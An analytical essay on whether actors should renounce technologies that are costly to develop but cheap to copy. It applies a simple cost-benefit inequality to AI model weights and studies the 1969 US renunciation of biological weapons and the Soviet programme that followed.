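# Renouncing technologies because they are cheap to copy, and what this implies for AI model weights

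## The argument from cheap copying

The argument from cheap copying is a reason to give up a technology one could make. Some products are expensive to develop but cheap to copy. A drug company may spend ten years finding a molecule that a competent chemist can then make from the patent. When the product is a weapon, or can easily be used as one, the first maker pays for research that lets its enemies make the weapon for much less. The maker may be better off if the product never exists. The biologist Matthew Meselson argued along these lines against American biological weapons before the United States gave them up in 1969, and people now make similar arguments about artificial intelligence.

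Development cost is what the first maker spends in money, time and skill to get a working product. Copying cost is what a later holder spends to get the same product. Proliferation is the spread of a capability to more holders, whether by theft, leak, sale, publication or imitation. Renunciation is a decision by someone who could develop, keep or release a technology not to do so.

A modern AI model is stored as a very long list of numbers, called its weights. Training, which sets those numbers, is the expensive part. The weights are then saved in a file, and anyone with the file and enough suitable computers can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the file and lets outsiders use the model only through its own service. The developer of an open-weight model posts the file for anyone to download, run and modify, and nobody can recall the copies afterwards. Frontier models,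 those at or near the highest level of capability at a given date, cost the most to train, but copying one still only means copying a file.

### The premises

Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. The product is costly to develop.
2. Once it exists, it is cheap to copy.
3. The maker cannot keep copies from others.
4. The harm from many holders exceeds the maker's gain.
5. Others would not soon have made it anyway.

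Therefore, an actor capable of making the product should renounce it.

Premise 1 is needed to support premise 5, though it may seem unnecessary because a weapon that was cheap to develop would spread too. If one clever person could make the product in a weekend, somebody else would have it by the next month, and the first maker's restraint would achieve nothing. The high cost of development makes it believable that nobody else will make the product for years.

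Nuclear weapons do not satisfy premise 2. A bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and a thief who has the blueprint still has to produce that material. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines a world in which a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass would be enough to make a nuclear bomb, and he doubts that cities would survive in it.

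Premises 3 and 5 are in tension because the states and firms best placed to steal a technology are often the ones best placed to invent it. The argument therefore requires a slightly unusual situation, in which others can copy the technology but lack the ability or interest to develop it themselves. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) describes such actors as occupying a "Goldilocks zone" of capability, where they can apply published knowledge but can't discover it themselves. Renunciation achieves little if the dangerous actors are all above or below this zone.

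Premise 4 leaves open whose harm counts. A scientist might count harm to everyone, while a defence ministry will mostly count harm to its own country. The argument can work even for the ministry, and *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gives two military examples. In the first, the United States depends on electronics more than its adversaries do, so it might sensibly decline to perfect weapons that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The second applies even when the weapon doesn't favour the enemy. Suppose a country is far ahead of its rival but can never keep secrets more than about one generation of weapons beyond the rival's level. Inventing faster won't widen its lead, but will give both countries more advanced weapons sooner, perhaps including ones that make wars far deadlier. Bostrom suggests that a country with overwhelming conventional forces might be foolish to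 rush to build a fission bomb long before its enemies could have built one.

He also gives the opposite case, in which a leader might reason that its discoveries will leak eventually but that a steady stream of new ones will keep it a few steps ahead. This works until the discoveries run out and the others catch up.

### Where a maker can stop, and what spreads

Renunciation can come at four points: before research, before there is a finished product, before publication, and before release.

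Stopping before research means leaving a question uninvestigated. Bostrom's example in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* is laser isotope separation, a way of enriching uranium that could make weapons material easier to produce. He can't see how slightly cheaper nuclear power would compensate for that. Stopping before a finished product means knowing roughly how to build something and not building it, as happened with the physicist Edward Teller's plans for a ten-gigaton bomb. Stopping before publication means keeping the results quiet, as Leo Szilard, who conceived the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, tried to persuade other physicists to do. Stopping before release means having a working product, perhaps with its results already published, and not handing it over. For an AI developer, the four decisions are whether to do the experiments, complete the training run, describe the methods, and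 post the weights.

Stopping early protects better, because there is nothing to steal. A developer that finishes a model and locks it away still has a file that a spy or a disgruntled employee can steal. But stopping early gives up more of the benefit, and the maker has to decide when it knows least about what the product would do.

The kind of information that leaks matters as much as the timing. The object itself can spread, or the instructions for making it, or only the knowledge that it can be made. Bostrom calls the danger from detailed content, such as a pathogen's genetic sequence, a data hazard, and the danger from a bare idea an idea hazard. A suitably prepared developer may be able to work out the rest from the idea alone. Drawing attention to even well-known facts can do damage, because it helps an adversary choose among a huge number of ways to do harm.

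The Soviet bomb shows that getting hold of a weapon, getting instructions for building it, and knowing that it works can differ in importance. No American bomb was stolen, but after Hiroshima the whole world knew that the bomb worked. Spies in the Manhattan Project, the American wartime bomb programme, supplied instructions, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war. Citing the historian David Holloway, Bostrom estimates that the Soviet effort would have taken only a year or two longer without espionage.

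Instructions are usually worth less than the object because of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and can't get from a document or sample. Shevlane and Dafoe make a similar distinction between the outputs of AI research. A scientific insight helps strong researchers who would not quite have reached it themselves. Code helps weaker researchers, since strong ones could rebuild it from the paper. Weights help people who lack the money to train a model.

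The knowledge that a technology is possible is the hardest kind to contain, and renouncing the technology can spread that knowledge. In Bostrom's retelling, Szilard could not persuade colleagues to keep quiet without telling them why, which gave the secret away. An adversary who notices an effort to hide something may also conclude that it is worth having.

### A simple model

The premises fit into one inequality. A maker should renounce if

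p × h × d > B

Here p is the chance that the technology leaks, h is the yearly harm from other holders if it does, and B is the maker's benefit from having it, in the same units as the harm. The counterfactual delay, d, is how many years later others would have had the technology if the first maker had not made or released it. Only those years count, because after them the others would have had it anyway.

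With the invented values p = 0.5, h = 4 and B = 10, if others would have needed nine more years, the expected harm is 0.5 × 4 × 9 = 18. This is more than B, so renunciation is better. If they would have needed six months, the expected harm is 0.5 × 4 × 0.5 = 1, which is far less than B, so renunciation is much worse. The break-even point is five years.

Renunciation is hard to justify when the delay is short. Even a certain leak only doubles the expected harm, to 2. The yearly harm would have to be above 40, ten times the assumed figure, before giving the technology up made sense. The objection that "someone else will build it anyway" is a claim that d is small, and it greatly weakens the case for renunciation because p can never exceed 1.

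The same inequality applies to open release, but p and B change. A developer that posts its weights sets p to 1, so with h = 4 and B = 10 the break-even delay falls from five years to two and a half. B now includes only the extra benefit of releasing the model instead of keeping it and selling access. Someone can therefore consistently think that training a model is fine but posting its weights is not.

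### What the model leaves out

The biggest omission is a rival getting there first. In the inequality, a maker who renounces loses B and nothing else. In reality it may wake up to find that a hostile power has the technology alone. Many Manhattan Project scientists justified their work by the danger of a Nazi bomb (and, as Bostrom notes, they kept working after Germany's defeat). A crude repair is to add the chance of that outcome, r, times the loss it would bring, L:

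p × h × d > B + r × L

With r = 0.5 and L = 20, also invented numbers, the right-hand side is 20. Renunciation now loses, 18 to 20, even with the nine-year delay. On AI, *The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that a state slowing down alone risks falling behind, so almost any sustained restraint implies international verification. Verification helps by lowering r, which one state can't do through good intentions alone.

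A single d also hides the question of who waits. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, starts from a laboratory that already has a model with both harmful and protective uses. Each group of outsiders gets its own rate, λ, of obtaining a substitute some other way: stealing the weights, say, or using a foreign release, or distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The average wait is 1/λ years. In the baseline, sophisticated adversaries have λ = 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, while defenders have λ = 0.70 and wait about 1.43. If the released model would give a group a capability of size q, the expected amount that release adds at time t is

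q × e^(−λt)

After two years that comes to about 15% of q for the sophisticated adversaries and 25% for the defenders, so withholding has held back defenders more than these adversaries. But opportunists, who have no other route to the technology and so a λ near zero, would gain nearly all of q from a release, and there may be many of them. Commey finds that each of four policies, from controlled access to nearly unrestricted release, is best under some of the assumptions considered. The rates are illustrative, but they show that estimating the effect from a single figure for "the delay" can get even its direction wrong.

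There is also a dispute about whether d should count at all when the others are one's own colleagues. A researcher who says "another group will publish this next month" is setting d at one month. If every group reasons this way, they all publish, and each correctly believes that it made no difference. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard d and have researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. That seems right for a small field whose members watch each other and can hold to a norm. It is much less persuasive when the next group is a foreign weapons laboratory that has never heard of the norm, because the scrupulous researcher then gives up all the benefits of publishing for only a month's delay.

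Finally, harm can vary from year to year, and one disaster during the delay could outweigh everything else in the sum. The years gained may also be worth more than the harm they postpone if somebody uses them to build a defence. If nobody does, the delay only postpones the harm. Bostrom would like protective technologies to arrive before destructive ones or, failing that, soon after.

### How often anyone stops

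None of this matters if capable actors never hold back. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, comes close to saying so in his book *The Coming Wave*. Harrison (2023) reports in *Efficacy of AI Activism* that Suleyman thinks "proliferation is the default" for technologies as general as AI. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727 and Japan shut itself off for almost three centuries, but both gave way in the long run. Harrison replies by asking how long the long run is. This is a good reply because the argument from cheap copying does not require d to be infinite, and in the invented example it required a d of five years.

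*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* (2023), by Jeffrey Heninger for the research group AI Impacts, makes the more specific claim that preventing invention is much easier than preventing spread. Invention tends to happen in one or a few cities, and it needs capital, educated people and the prospect of profit. If regulation crushes such a cluster, the cluster typically does not move to another country. Copying needs much less, since the designs and skills already exist and everyone can see the benefit. Heninger's evidence includes nuclear power and nuclear weapons. Countries building new nuclear plants still use designs from before 1970, and about ten countries have nuclear weapons, though by his count only two developed them independently.

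The second half of the claim has held at least once. England tried to keep the machines of the Industrial Revolution to itself but, according to *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), failed to slow their spread abroad significantly. The evidence for the first half is weaker. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* reviews three cases of restraint, including geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet. Geoengineering could bring benefits of $1–10 trillion a year for $1–10 billion, yet opponents have effectively blocked even the research. But no single actor would receive all those benefits, and AI Impacts treats this as the biggest reason to doubt that anyone resisted a strong temptation. In the model's terms, B may have been small all along, whereas companies that sell AI do receive the money it brings in.

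Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, has compiled the widest collection of cases, a survey of "paths untaken" that lists about 160 candidates for technological delay, restraint or abandonment. He warns that many of them need much more analysis. His essay *Paths Untaken* (2022), on the legal site Verfassungsblog, defines restraint as indefinitely holding back from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. The examples include radiological "death dust", nuclear-powered aircraft and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. States also abandoned most of the 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes they undertook or considered. Maas thinks the true number of cases is higher, because weapons that were never built are easier to overlook than those that were.

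Some programmes ended because of cost, some because of bureaucratic infighting, and a few because of real concern about risk or treaty commitments. The essay does not list cheap copying among the reasons, so although its survey is decent evidence that capable actors sometimes stop, it is very weak evidence that this argument stops them. Maas is also cautious about applying the record to AI. Several of the abandoned technologies were far from an uncertain payoff, had nothing profitable to sell in the meantime, and belonged to a single institution that could end the work. AI has many developers, and they have been selling intermediate versions for years.

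## The United States gives up biological weapons, 1969–1970

In November 1969 President Richard Nixon ended the American programme for making biological weapons, which use living organisms to spread disease. Three months later he extended the ban to toxins, the poisons that some organisms produce. The programme was 27 years old and had a working arsenal. Matthew Meselson had been arguing against it since 1963 because he thought it would give the world a cheap strategic weapon. The government's own papers, which are now mostly public, indicate that his argument played only a small part in the decision.

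### Meselson at Fort Detrick

Meselson was a Harvard scientist known for an experiment on how DNA copies itself. In the summer of 1963 he took a temporary job at the new US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency. The agency assigned him to nuclear weapons in Europe, but he knew nothing about them and asked to work on chemical and biological weapons instead. He says in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, an interview he gave at 94, that he then visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons centre in Maryland. A colonel showed him a building about seven storeys high, with fake windows, where the army made anthrax spores. When Meselson asked why, the colonel said that anthrax would be cheaper than nuclear weapons.

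The colonel was recommending the weapon, but Meselson thought its cheapness was the best reason to get rid of it. The United States could afford hydrogen bombs and hardly anyone else could. He reasoned that America was best off if strategic weapons were so expensive that only it could have them, and next best off if only it and its friends could. A strategic weapon that anybody could afford, such as a hydrogen bomb that people could make "for a dollar a piece", would remove that advantage.

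The argument rests only on harm to the United States, much like Bostrom's example of electromagnetic pulse weapons. It doesn't require believing that biological weapons are wicked or caring about the rest of the world. Meselson thought the argument was irrefutable and that he only had to get it to the president.

This argument is weakened, though, because Meselson thought biological weapons would be cheap even for a country developing them from scratch. If a poor country could make them without American help, American restraint would not obviously stop it.

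### The argument reaches an official paper

Meselson was recalling events from sixty years earlier, and he gets some details wrong. For example, he credits Ronald Reagan with the missile defence proposals of the 1960s, and he doubts that the military ever standardised a biological weapon, although officials recorded in 1969 that it had standardised a missile warhead. But his account is right in outline. He remembers the agency's director asking McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, to look into these weapons, and Bundy telling the agency to do it. A 1966 memorandum by Adrian Fisher, the agency's deputy director, confirms that the agency had been studying the weapons since November 1963 at the national security adviser's request.

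The paper attached to that memorandum, Fisher's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy*, is good evidence that officials took proliferation seriously well before Nixon. It starts from the hypothesis that lethal chemical and biological weapons spreading to more states was against the national interest. The Defense and State Departments had each drafted a policy by then, and the agency complained that neither draft gave proliferation enough weight. Studies in early 1964 had found no imminent danger, but worrying signs had since come from Israel, Egypt, Iraq and Indonesia.

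The agency wanted the United States to refuse other states any help in acquiring these weapons, to sign no new agreements to exchange technical data on them, and to release little information to the public. It also wanted the government to avoid anything that might encourage others to want them.

It made giving up U.S. biological weapons conditional on an international agreement and adequate means of verification. The officials who worried most about proliferation therefore accepted something close to Meselson's premise but stopped well short of his conclusion.

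### The 1969 review

By 1969 chemical and biological weapons had become an embarrassment for the United States. There had been accidents with chemical weapons, American forces were using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, Congress was threatening restrictions, and Britain had proposed a treaty against biological weapons. In his *Statement on Chemical and Biological Defense Policies and Programs* (1969), published in the *Public Papers of the Presidents*, Nixon admitted that nobody had reviewed the policy on these weapons in over 15 years and that its objectives were unclear.

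Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, asked for an immediate review in April. Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, backed the idea, and on 28 May the White House ordered a study, National Security Study Memorandum 59 (NSSM 59). According to the document summaries in the Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, the Pentagon was late with its contribution and Kissinger had to extend the deadline to 5 October. Laird wanted the views of all the interested parts of his department. His own office favoured keeping only defensive research, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, leaned towards keeping the weapons.

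Staff of the National Security Council, which advises the president on defence and foreign policy, summarised the results in a ten-page top secret paper that went to Kissinger for a meeting on 30 October. They described biological agents as relatively inexpensive and thought virtually any industrial nation could produce them. Meselson had started from the same premise, but the staff did not base their argument on it. They argued that the weapons had no clearly defined military use. Retaliating with them would be slow, because it would take time to notice an attack, more time to strike back, and still more for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff also argued that in any war where the United States wanted to kill whole populations, it would already be using nuclear weapons.

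Kissinger went into the meeting with three options, listed in *Talking Points Prepared for the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published. The United States could keep a full capability, only weapons meant to incapacitate, or only research, which could cover both offence and defence or defence alone. According to the notes, the country could quickly resume producing agents if it kept a research base and held the existing factory ready. This made giving up the weapons look less drastic.

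The Interdepartmental Political-Military Group, a committee of officials from several departments, then revised the full study, dated 10 November. *US Policy on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969) lists three arguments for keeping a lethal biological capability: it might deter others from using such weapons; once given up, it could not be rebuilt in time if a threat appeared; and it preserved an option "at very little additional cost". The arguments listed against it are that nobody could be certain of controlling the area affected, that the United States did not seem to need such weapons to deter a biological attack, and that having them limited its flexibility in arms control.

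Proliferation is not on the list, although the officials had thought of it. Earlier in the same report they wrote that states with even a limited industrial base could acquire crude chemical and biological weapons, that much of the technology was public, and that a limited capability "need not be expensive". They also used proliferation as an argument on other questions, but not on America's own lethal biological weapons. One objection to tear gas in combat was that it might weaken the barriers against the spread of chemical weapons. One reason to ratify the Geneva Protocol, the 1925 treaty against using chemical and biological weapons, was that it would strengthen restraints on proliferation.

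In that debate, low cost came up as a reason to keep biological weapons. A general could reasonably object to giving up an option that cost so little. The whole biological programme cost $36.4 million a year, about a fifth of the $172 million proposed for chemical warfare. Most of the biological money went on research, and only $7 million went on replenishing stocks and running the production plant.

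### The meeting of 18 November

*U.S. Chemical and Biological Warfare Policy* (Mauroni 2014), a collection of declassified documents, reprints the paper that Kissinger sent Nixon before the full council met. The paper splits the research option in two, making four options in all, and recommends research for defensive purposes only. Every agency except the Joint Chiefs agreed. Its arguments concern deterrence, uncertain effects, the risk of escalation, international law and technological surprise.

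Nixon opened the meeting by calling the subject difficult and unpleasant, and said "we have little real knowledge" about it. General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, then argued for keeping the weapons. He said the American stockpile was small, measured in pounds rather than tons. The production plant could start up in 30 days, but if the government closed it, reopening would take two or three years. He also argued that the programme was cheap and that being unable to respond to an attack would be a catastrophe.

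Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, was not convinced that retaliation would work. The disease might take two weeks to incubate, and retaliating might take two more. Nobody knew how the disease would spread or whether it would start an epidemic. DuBridge thought the science was unclear, which is a weaker claim than saying the weapons could not work.

Wheeler soon gave up most of his position. He said the chiefs felt less strongly about biological weapons than about chemical ones, and would like a minimal research programme directed at defence.

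Laird worried instead about losing chemical weapons, which he wanted to keep. He saw no deterrent value in biological weapons and wanted to renounce them, but opponents of biological warfare opposed chemical warfare too, because everyone lumped the two together. He had complained about this months earlier, when he told his staff to stop using the combined term "CBW". Now he told Nixon that the country was close to losing its chemical capability, and that the study lacked a plan for handling Congress and the public. Nixon agreed that the study was not a good paper.

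### What Nixon renounced

Nixon announced his decision on 25 November. The National Security Council's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* (1969), or NSDM 35, put it into effect. The memorandum began by abolishing the term "CBW", as Laird had wanted. It renounced all use of biological weapons, lethal or incapacitating, and confined the programme to defensive research. Laird was to recommend how to dispose of the existing stocks, and the United States would support the principles of the British draft treaty.

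The order still allowed researchers to study offensive aspects of biological agents when designing defences required it. This exception was sensible, since it's hard to prepare for an attack without knowing what one would look like, but it meant that some of the relevant knowledge would keep accumulating.

The United States placed much looser limits on chemical weapons. It promised not to use lethal or incapacitating chemicals first, but kept the ability to retaliate with them. The promise did not cover tear gas and herbicides, which the country was using in Vietnam.

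### Toxins

The new policy depended on separating chemical weapons from biological ones, and toxins could be placed in either category. Living things produce toxins, but toxins are not themselves alive, and a good chemist might be able to synthesise them. If toxins counted as chemical weapons, the army could keep them. By December newspapers were reporting a dispute inside the government, and the White House ordered another study.

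In Meselson's account, the Joint Chiefs wanted to keep all toxins, and the State Department wanted to renounce them all. In his paper for Nixon, Kissinger took a middle position, favoured by Laird, that would give up toxins made by organisms but permit those made by chemists. The two kinds would have been hard to tell apart on a battlefield. Meselson guesses that Kissinger chose this position to avoid a fight with Laird.

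Meselson's own paper, *What Policy for Toxins?* (January 1970), made military and scientific points but also had a section on the president's authority and credibility. This was unusual for him, since he thought of himself as a technical adviser, but a Washington Post editorial had struck him. He remembers the line as "How can the president renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism?" He has probably misremembered the first half, because Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. Still, a president who had just won praise for giving up germ weapons would look foolish keeping the poisons that germs make.

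Nixon decided in Key Biscayne, Florida, to renounce all toxins, however they were produced. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and added, in cruder language, that nobody cared much about toxins.

This is Meselson's memory of what Kissinger said Nixon thought, so it deserves some caution. It still sounds true, partly because it makes the rest of Meselson's paper look bad. Cheap copying also plays no role in it.

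### How much did cheap copying matter?

Nixon and Kissinger were the two men best placed to explain the decision, but the National Security Archive points out that neither mentions it in his memoirs.

Meselson had access to Kissinger, whom he knew from Harvard. He says he gave Kissinger *The Andromeda Strain*, Michael Crichton's novel about a deadly organism from space, and that Kissinger passed it to Nixon, who was impressed. The index of letters in the Meselson Archive's *1969* lists a 23 June note from Kissinger thanking him for the book. But most of the letters listed with a subject that year are about other things, especially tear gas and the Geneva Protocol. The papers listed among the key documents in the Meselson Archive's *Nixon Biological Weapons Decision 1969* are about the Protocol and toxins. Meselson may well have made his argument about cheap weapons to Kissinger in conversation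 or in other papers, but these lists don't show that it influenced anyone.

Historians have given the fear of proliferation more weight than it has in the options papers. In *Biological warfare* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2000), a review of Ed Regis's book *The Biology of Doom*, the arms control specialist Jonathan Tucker finds it plausible that American planners feared a "poor man's atomic bomb" in the hands of hostile Third World countries. He also suggests that Nixon wanted to deflect criticism over Vietnam while keeping the option of modernising the chemical arsenal. In a later study, Tucker and the historian Erin Mahan list the wish to discourage a poor man's atomic bomb as one reason for the decision, alongside low military value, public relations and the hope of progress in other arms talks.

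Laird's remarks at the November meeting support the Vietnam and chemical weapons explanation fairly well. The diplomatic explanation also has good support. The Office of the Historian's *Preface* (2007) describes the announcement as a step meant to prepare the way for ratifying the Geneva Protocol and for a treaty against biological weapons. Concern about proliferation may have played an indirect part here. The November study argued that if the United States was giving up lethal biological weapons, it should want other countries to promise the same. This argument is about other countries' weapons, but it takes the American decision as already made.

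The same officials had written that a limited capability in either chemical or biological weapons need not be expensive. If cheap copying had been decisive, it should have counted against both, yet Nixon kept chemical weapons, which his generals wanted, and gave up biological weapons, which they could do without. The comparison isn't perfect. Chemical weapons need much larger quantities to cover the same area, so they were a less convincing substitute for a nuclear bomb, and Meselson's argument was about strategic weapons. Even so, military demand predicts Nixon's choices better than copying cost does.

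Nearly everyone involved in the decision thought that the benefit, B in the inequality p × h × d > B, was close to zero. In the earlier invented example, cutting B from 10 to 0.2 shortens the break-even delay from five years to about five weeks. With B that low, almost any worry, about proliferation or anything else, would be enough to justify giving up the weapons. We therefore can't infer from the American decision how much the argument from cheap copying would weigh against a weapon that a government badly wanted.

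Mauroni, a former army chemical officer, does not accept that B was so small. He thinks chemical and biological weapons at least offered a buffer between conventional and nuclear war, and he considers it naive to expect a safer world without them. But Wheeler could have pressed that case for biological weapons in November 1969, and he dropped it during a meeting that lasted an hour or two.

### Withholding a weapon and discouraging others

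Even if fear of proliferation did play some part, giving up the weapon might have helped prevent it in two different ways. One is withholding, where the United States does not create a product, so nobody can steal it, buy it or learn from it. The other is discouragement, where the United States persuades other governments that the weapon isn't worth having.

The argument from cheap copying is usually an argument for withholding a technology, and by 1969 it was late for that. The army had already done the expensive work. According to Tucker, it had stockpiled seven agents and held large field trials, and the programme had only just reached fruition after 25 years. The United States had also been exchanging research with Britain, Canada and Australia. It spent the next three years destroying its stocks, so no one could steal them, but this could not erase what its scientists knew or had written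 down.

Ending the programme meant that America would stop producing improvements for other states to copy. This still mattered because, although many states might be able to make a crude weapon, refining and testing one takes years. But poor countries were thought to be able to make crude weapons, and they did not need American improvements to do so.

Discouraging other governments from deciding to have biological weapons avoids this difficulty. It also answers the objection to Meselson's argument that these weapons were cheap for everyone. In the Statecraft interview, he calls the decision to have them the rate-limiting step, meaning the slowest one, which limits the speed of the whole process. He thinks that once a government has decided, making some such weapons does not take much sophistication or money. If he is right, the counterfactual delay is mostly the time before a government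 decides, and another country's example might lengthen that time by years even if it doesn't change what the government could build.

Nixon told the public that biological weapons were unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable, and that they might cause global epidemics. Tucker thinks this was misleading. He says that field trials had shown that the weapons behaved fairly predictably, and that none of the agents in the American arsenal spread from person to person. On this reading, Nixon was telling the world that the weapons had little military value even though the US Army had shown that they could kill on a very large scale.

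Tucker is probably right about the weapons, but it is less clear that Nixon was bluffing. His advisers were telling each other much the same thing in secret. The council's staff called the weapons unreliable and hard to control in a top secret summary, where there was no foreign audience to fool, and DuBridge told Nixon in person that nobody knew how a disease would spread. The dissent, in a footnote to the November study, was that tests had shown the weapons could be controlled in anything short of a strategic attack. The people who had run the trials and the people who advised the president seem simply to have disagreed.

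The harder problem is that the American reasoning might not persuade the countries Meselson was worried about, which had no nuclear weapons. As the staff summary makes plain, biological weapons were of little use to the United States largely because it had nuclear weapons. A country without them could accept the American reasoning and still conclude that it did not apply to itself.

Withholding a weapon and discouraging others from making it also call for opposite behaviour. Someone trying to withhold a weapon should keep quiet about it, which is Meselson's instinct. He says that most of what he wrote was for private circulation, because a warning about biological weapons might interest someone who had never considered them. The arms control agency wanted tight control of information in 1966 for similar reasons. But to set an example for other countries, Nixon had to announce that America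 was giving the weapons up, which reminded everyone that it had thought them worth making.

An announcement also has to be believable, which may be why toxins mattered more than their military value would suggest. Keeping a few chemically synthesized toxins would have done little to help anyone copy them, but it would have strongly suggested that the United States was holding on to something very similar to the germ weapons it was renouncing. Giving up those toxins too made the American example clearer, whether Nixon was thinking of foreign governments or of the Washington Post.

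Regis considers the decision naive, because the Soviet Union continued its own programme after signing the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons. Tucker calls that judgement too harsh. He thinks many more states would probably have tried to acquire these weapons if the United States had not made them less respectable by giving them up.

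## What other states did after the American renunciation

The American example did not discourage the Soviet Union. About two years after Nixon's announcement, Soviet leaders approved a huge secret expansion of their own biological weapons programme. They kept it going for two decades, for most of that time in breach of a treaty that banned it. A few other states ran programmes too. Most never did, but it is hard to say how much the American example influenced them.

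### A treaty without inspections

The renunciation helped produce a treaty. British officials wanted to deal with biological weapons before chemical ones, and Cross (2021) describes how the United States used its influence to support this approach after giving up its own biological weapons. The Soviet Union objected at first but agreed in 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members may not develop, produce, stockpile, acquire, keep or transfer biological weapons.

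The British draft had also banned research on the weapons and provided for on-site inspection. American and Soviet negotiators deleted both provisions, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), written testimony to Congress by a historian of the programme. That left a promise to cooperate with any investigation started by the UN Security Council (Nuclear Threat Initiative, *Biological Weapons Convention*). The Soviet Union had a veto on the Council, so in practice nobody could investigate it without its consent.

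Diplomats later spent about ten years trying to add inspections. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss some cheaters and put American biodefence and drug companies at risk, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. In his Statecraft interview, Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association, which he says assumed that companies would hate inspections and never asked them. After the Americans had walked out, Roy Vagelos of the drug company Merck told Meselson over lunch that Merck would welcome inspectors in its factories, because its real secrets were in its research laboratories. SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, reports that the talks were still deadlocked at the end of 2025.

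Meselson still thinks an unverified treaty is worth having, for a reason he got from a friend, a former Soviet arms negotiator. A committee usually decides whether to start a weapons programme, and one of its members, from the foreign ministry, asks what will happen if the other side finds out. Heads of state need to be able to believe each other, so the committee may reject the programme because their leader would have to lie to another leader.

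This may well describe some governments, but it does not describe the Soviet one.

### Biopreparat

The Soviet programme dated from 1928. At the end of 1971, a few months before the Soviet Union signed the convention, the Communist Party's Central Committee approved a massive expansion of the programme. A top secret edict that year created Biopreparat, an organisation that looked like part of the civilian biotechnology industry but answered to the military. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, calls the result by far the largest and most sophisticated programme in the world. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities, including factories meant to start producing agents by the ton if war with the United States looked likely. The programme employed tens of thousands of people, while most national programmes had fewer than 100.

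The Soviets built this program just as the Americans were giving theirs up, and Zilinskas attributes much of that decision to a scientist who wanted money. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist and adviser to the Politburo, knew that Soviet biology had fallen far behind the West. Colleagues credited him with saying that nobody in the party would pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support." The line may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists whom Zilinskas and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership.

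He needed the army as well, and there the American decision may have come close to having the effect its supporters hoped for. Some officials in the defence ministry already thought the old programme was ineffective and, with Soviet nuclear forces growing, unnecessary. Nixon's advisers had reached much the same conclusion, and Zilinskas suggests that their decision may have strengthened the Soviet sceptics. General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the programme, countered that the Americans were lying and had simply moved the work into companies and universities. Zilinskas is partly reconstructing this argument, since the archives are closed, but it fits the accounts of former scientists from the secret laboratories, all of whom told their interviewers that they had to attend KGB briefings on the supposedly continuing American programme.

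There was no such programme. The heads of Soviet intelligence probably knew this, but they had little reason to pass it on. The Americans had let the press watch them destroy their stocks. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former weapons buildings that were about to become cancer laboratories, though he complained that the visit was superficial.

The FBI and the army had been feeding false information to Soviet intelligence since 1965, and after November 1969 they foolishly used a double agent to suggest that a secret American programme was still running. The White House and the CIA found out in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of the year. Historians have not settled how much harm this did. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a summary of Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history, reports that the campaign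 may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports a stronger claim from the same book, that Soviet officials apparently made more of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly thought the Americans were doing so. In 2014 Leitenberg told Congress that, judging by his interviews, the false messages had not affected the decision to violate the treaty. He added that the Central Committee papers he had obtained never mention the messages, but those papers begin in 1986, so they provide little evidence about 1971.

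These claims are compatible if false beliefs affected how much the Soviets produced but not whether they had a programme. Inspections could have provided better proof of American sincerity. That proof seems unlikely to have stopped Ovchinnikov, who wanted the laboratories either way, but it would have made Smirnov's job harder.

The West learned the scale of the programme from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a major institute, defected to Britain in 1989. (Leitenberg dates this to late October, Zilinskas to March.) Ken Alibek, an army colonel with seventeen years in Biopreparat, followed in 1992, and writes in *Biohazard* that he gave American officials their first comprehensive picture of the programme. Between the two departures, American and British leaders and diplomats pressed Moscow as many as fifteen times to close it. The National Security Archive's *Cracking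 open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (2010) introduces Kremlin papers in which the leadership debated how to cover up the programme. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, knew about the weapons and repeatedly denied to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher that they existed, even though such a lie was supposed to be too damaging to risk.

Boris Yeltsin admitted to the Soviet biological weapons programme in 1992 and promised to end it. But the defence ministry never opened its three main laboratories to foreigners, and Russia now denies that the Soviet Union ever had an offensive programme.

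For nearly twenty years, then, the United States was in the position that the term r × L stands for, having given up a technology that a hostile rival had. For most of that time, it did not know this. The loss turned out to be small because the Soviet Union never fought the war it was preparing for. Leitenberg also found that Soviet delivery systems could not have reached the continental United States apart from Alaska, though Europe and China were within range.

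### Iraq, South Africa and the count of programmes

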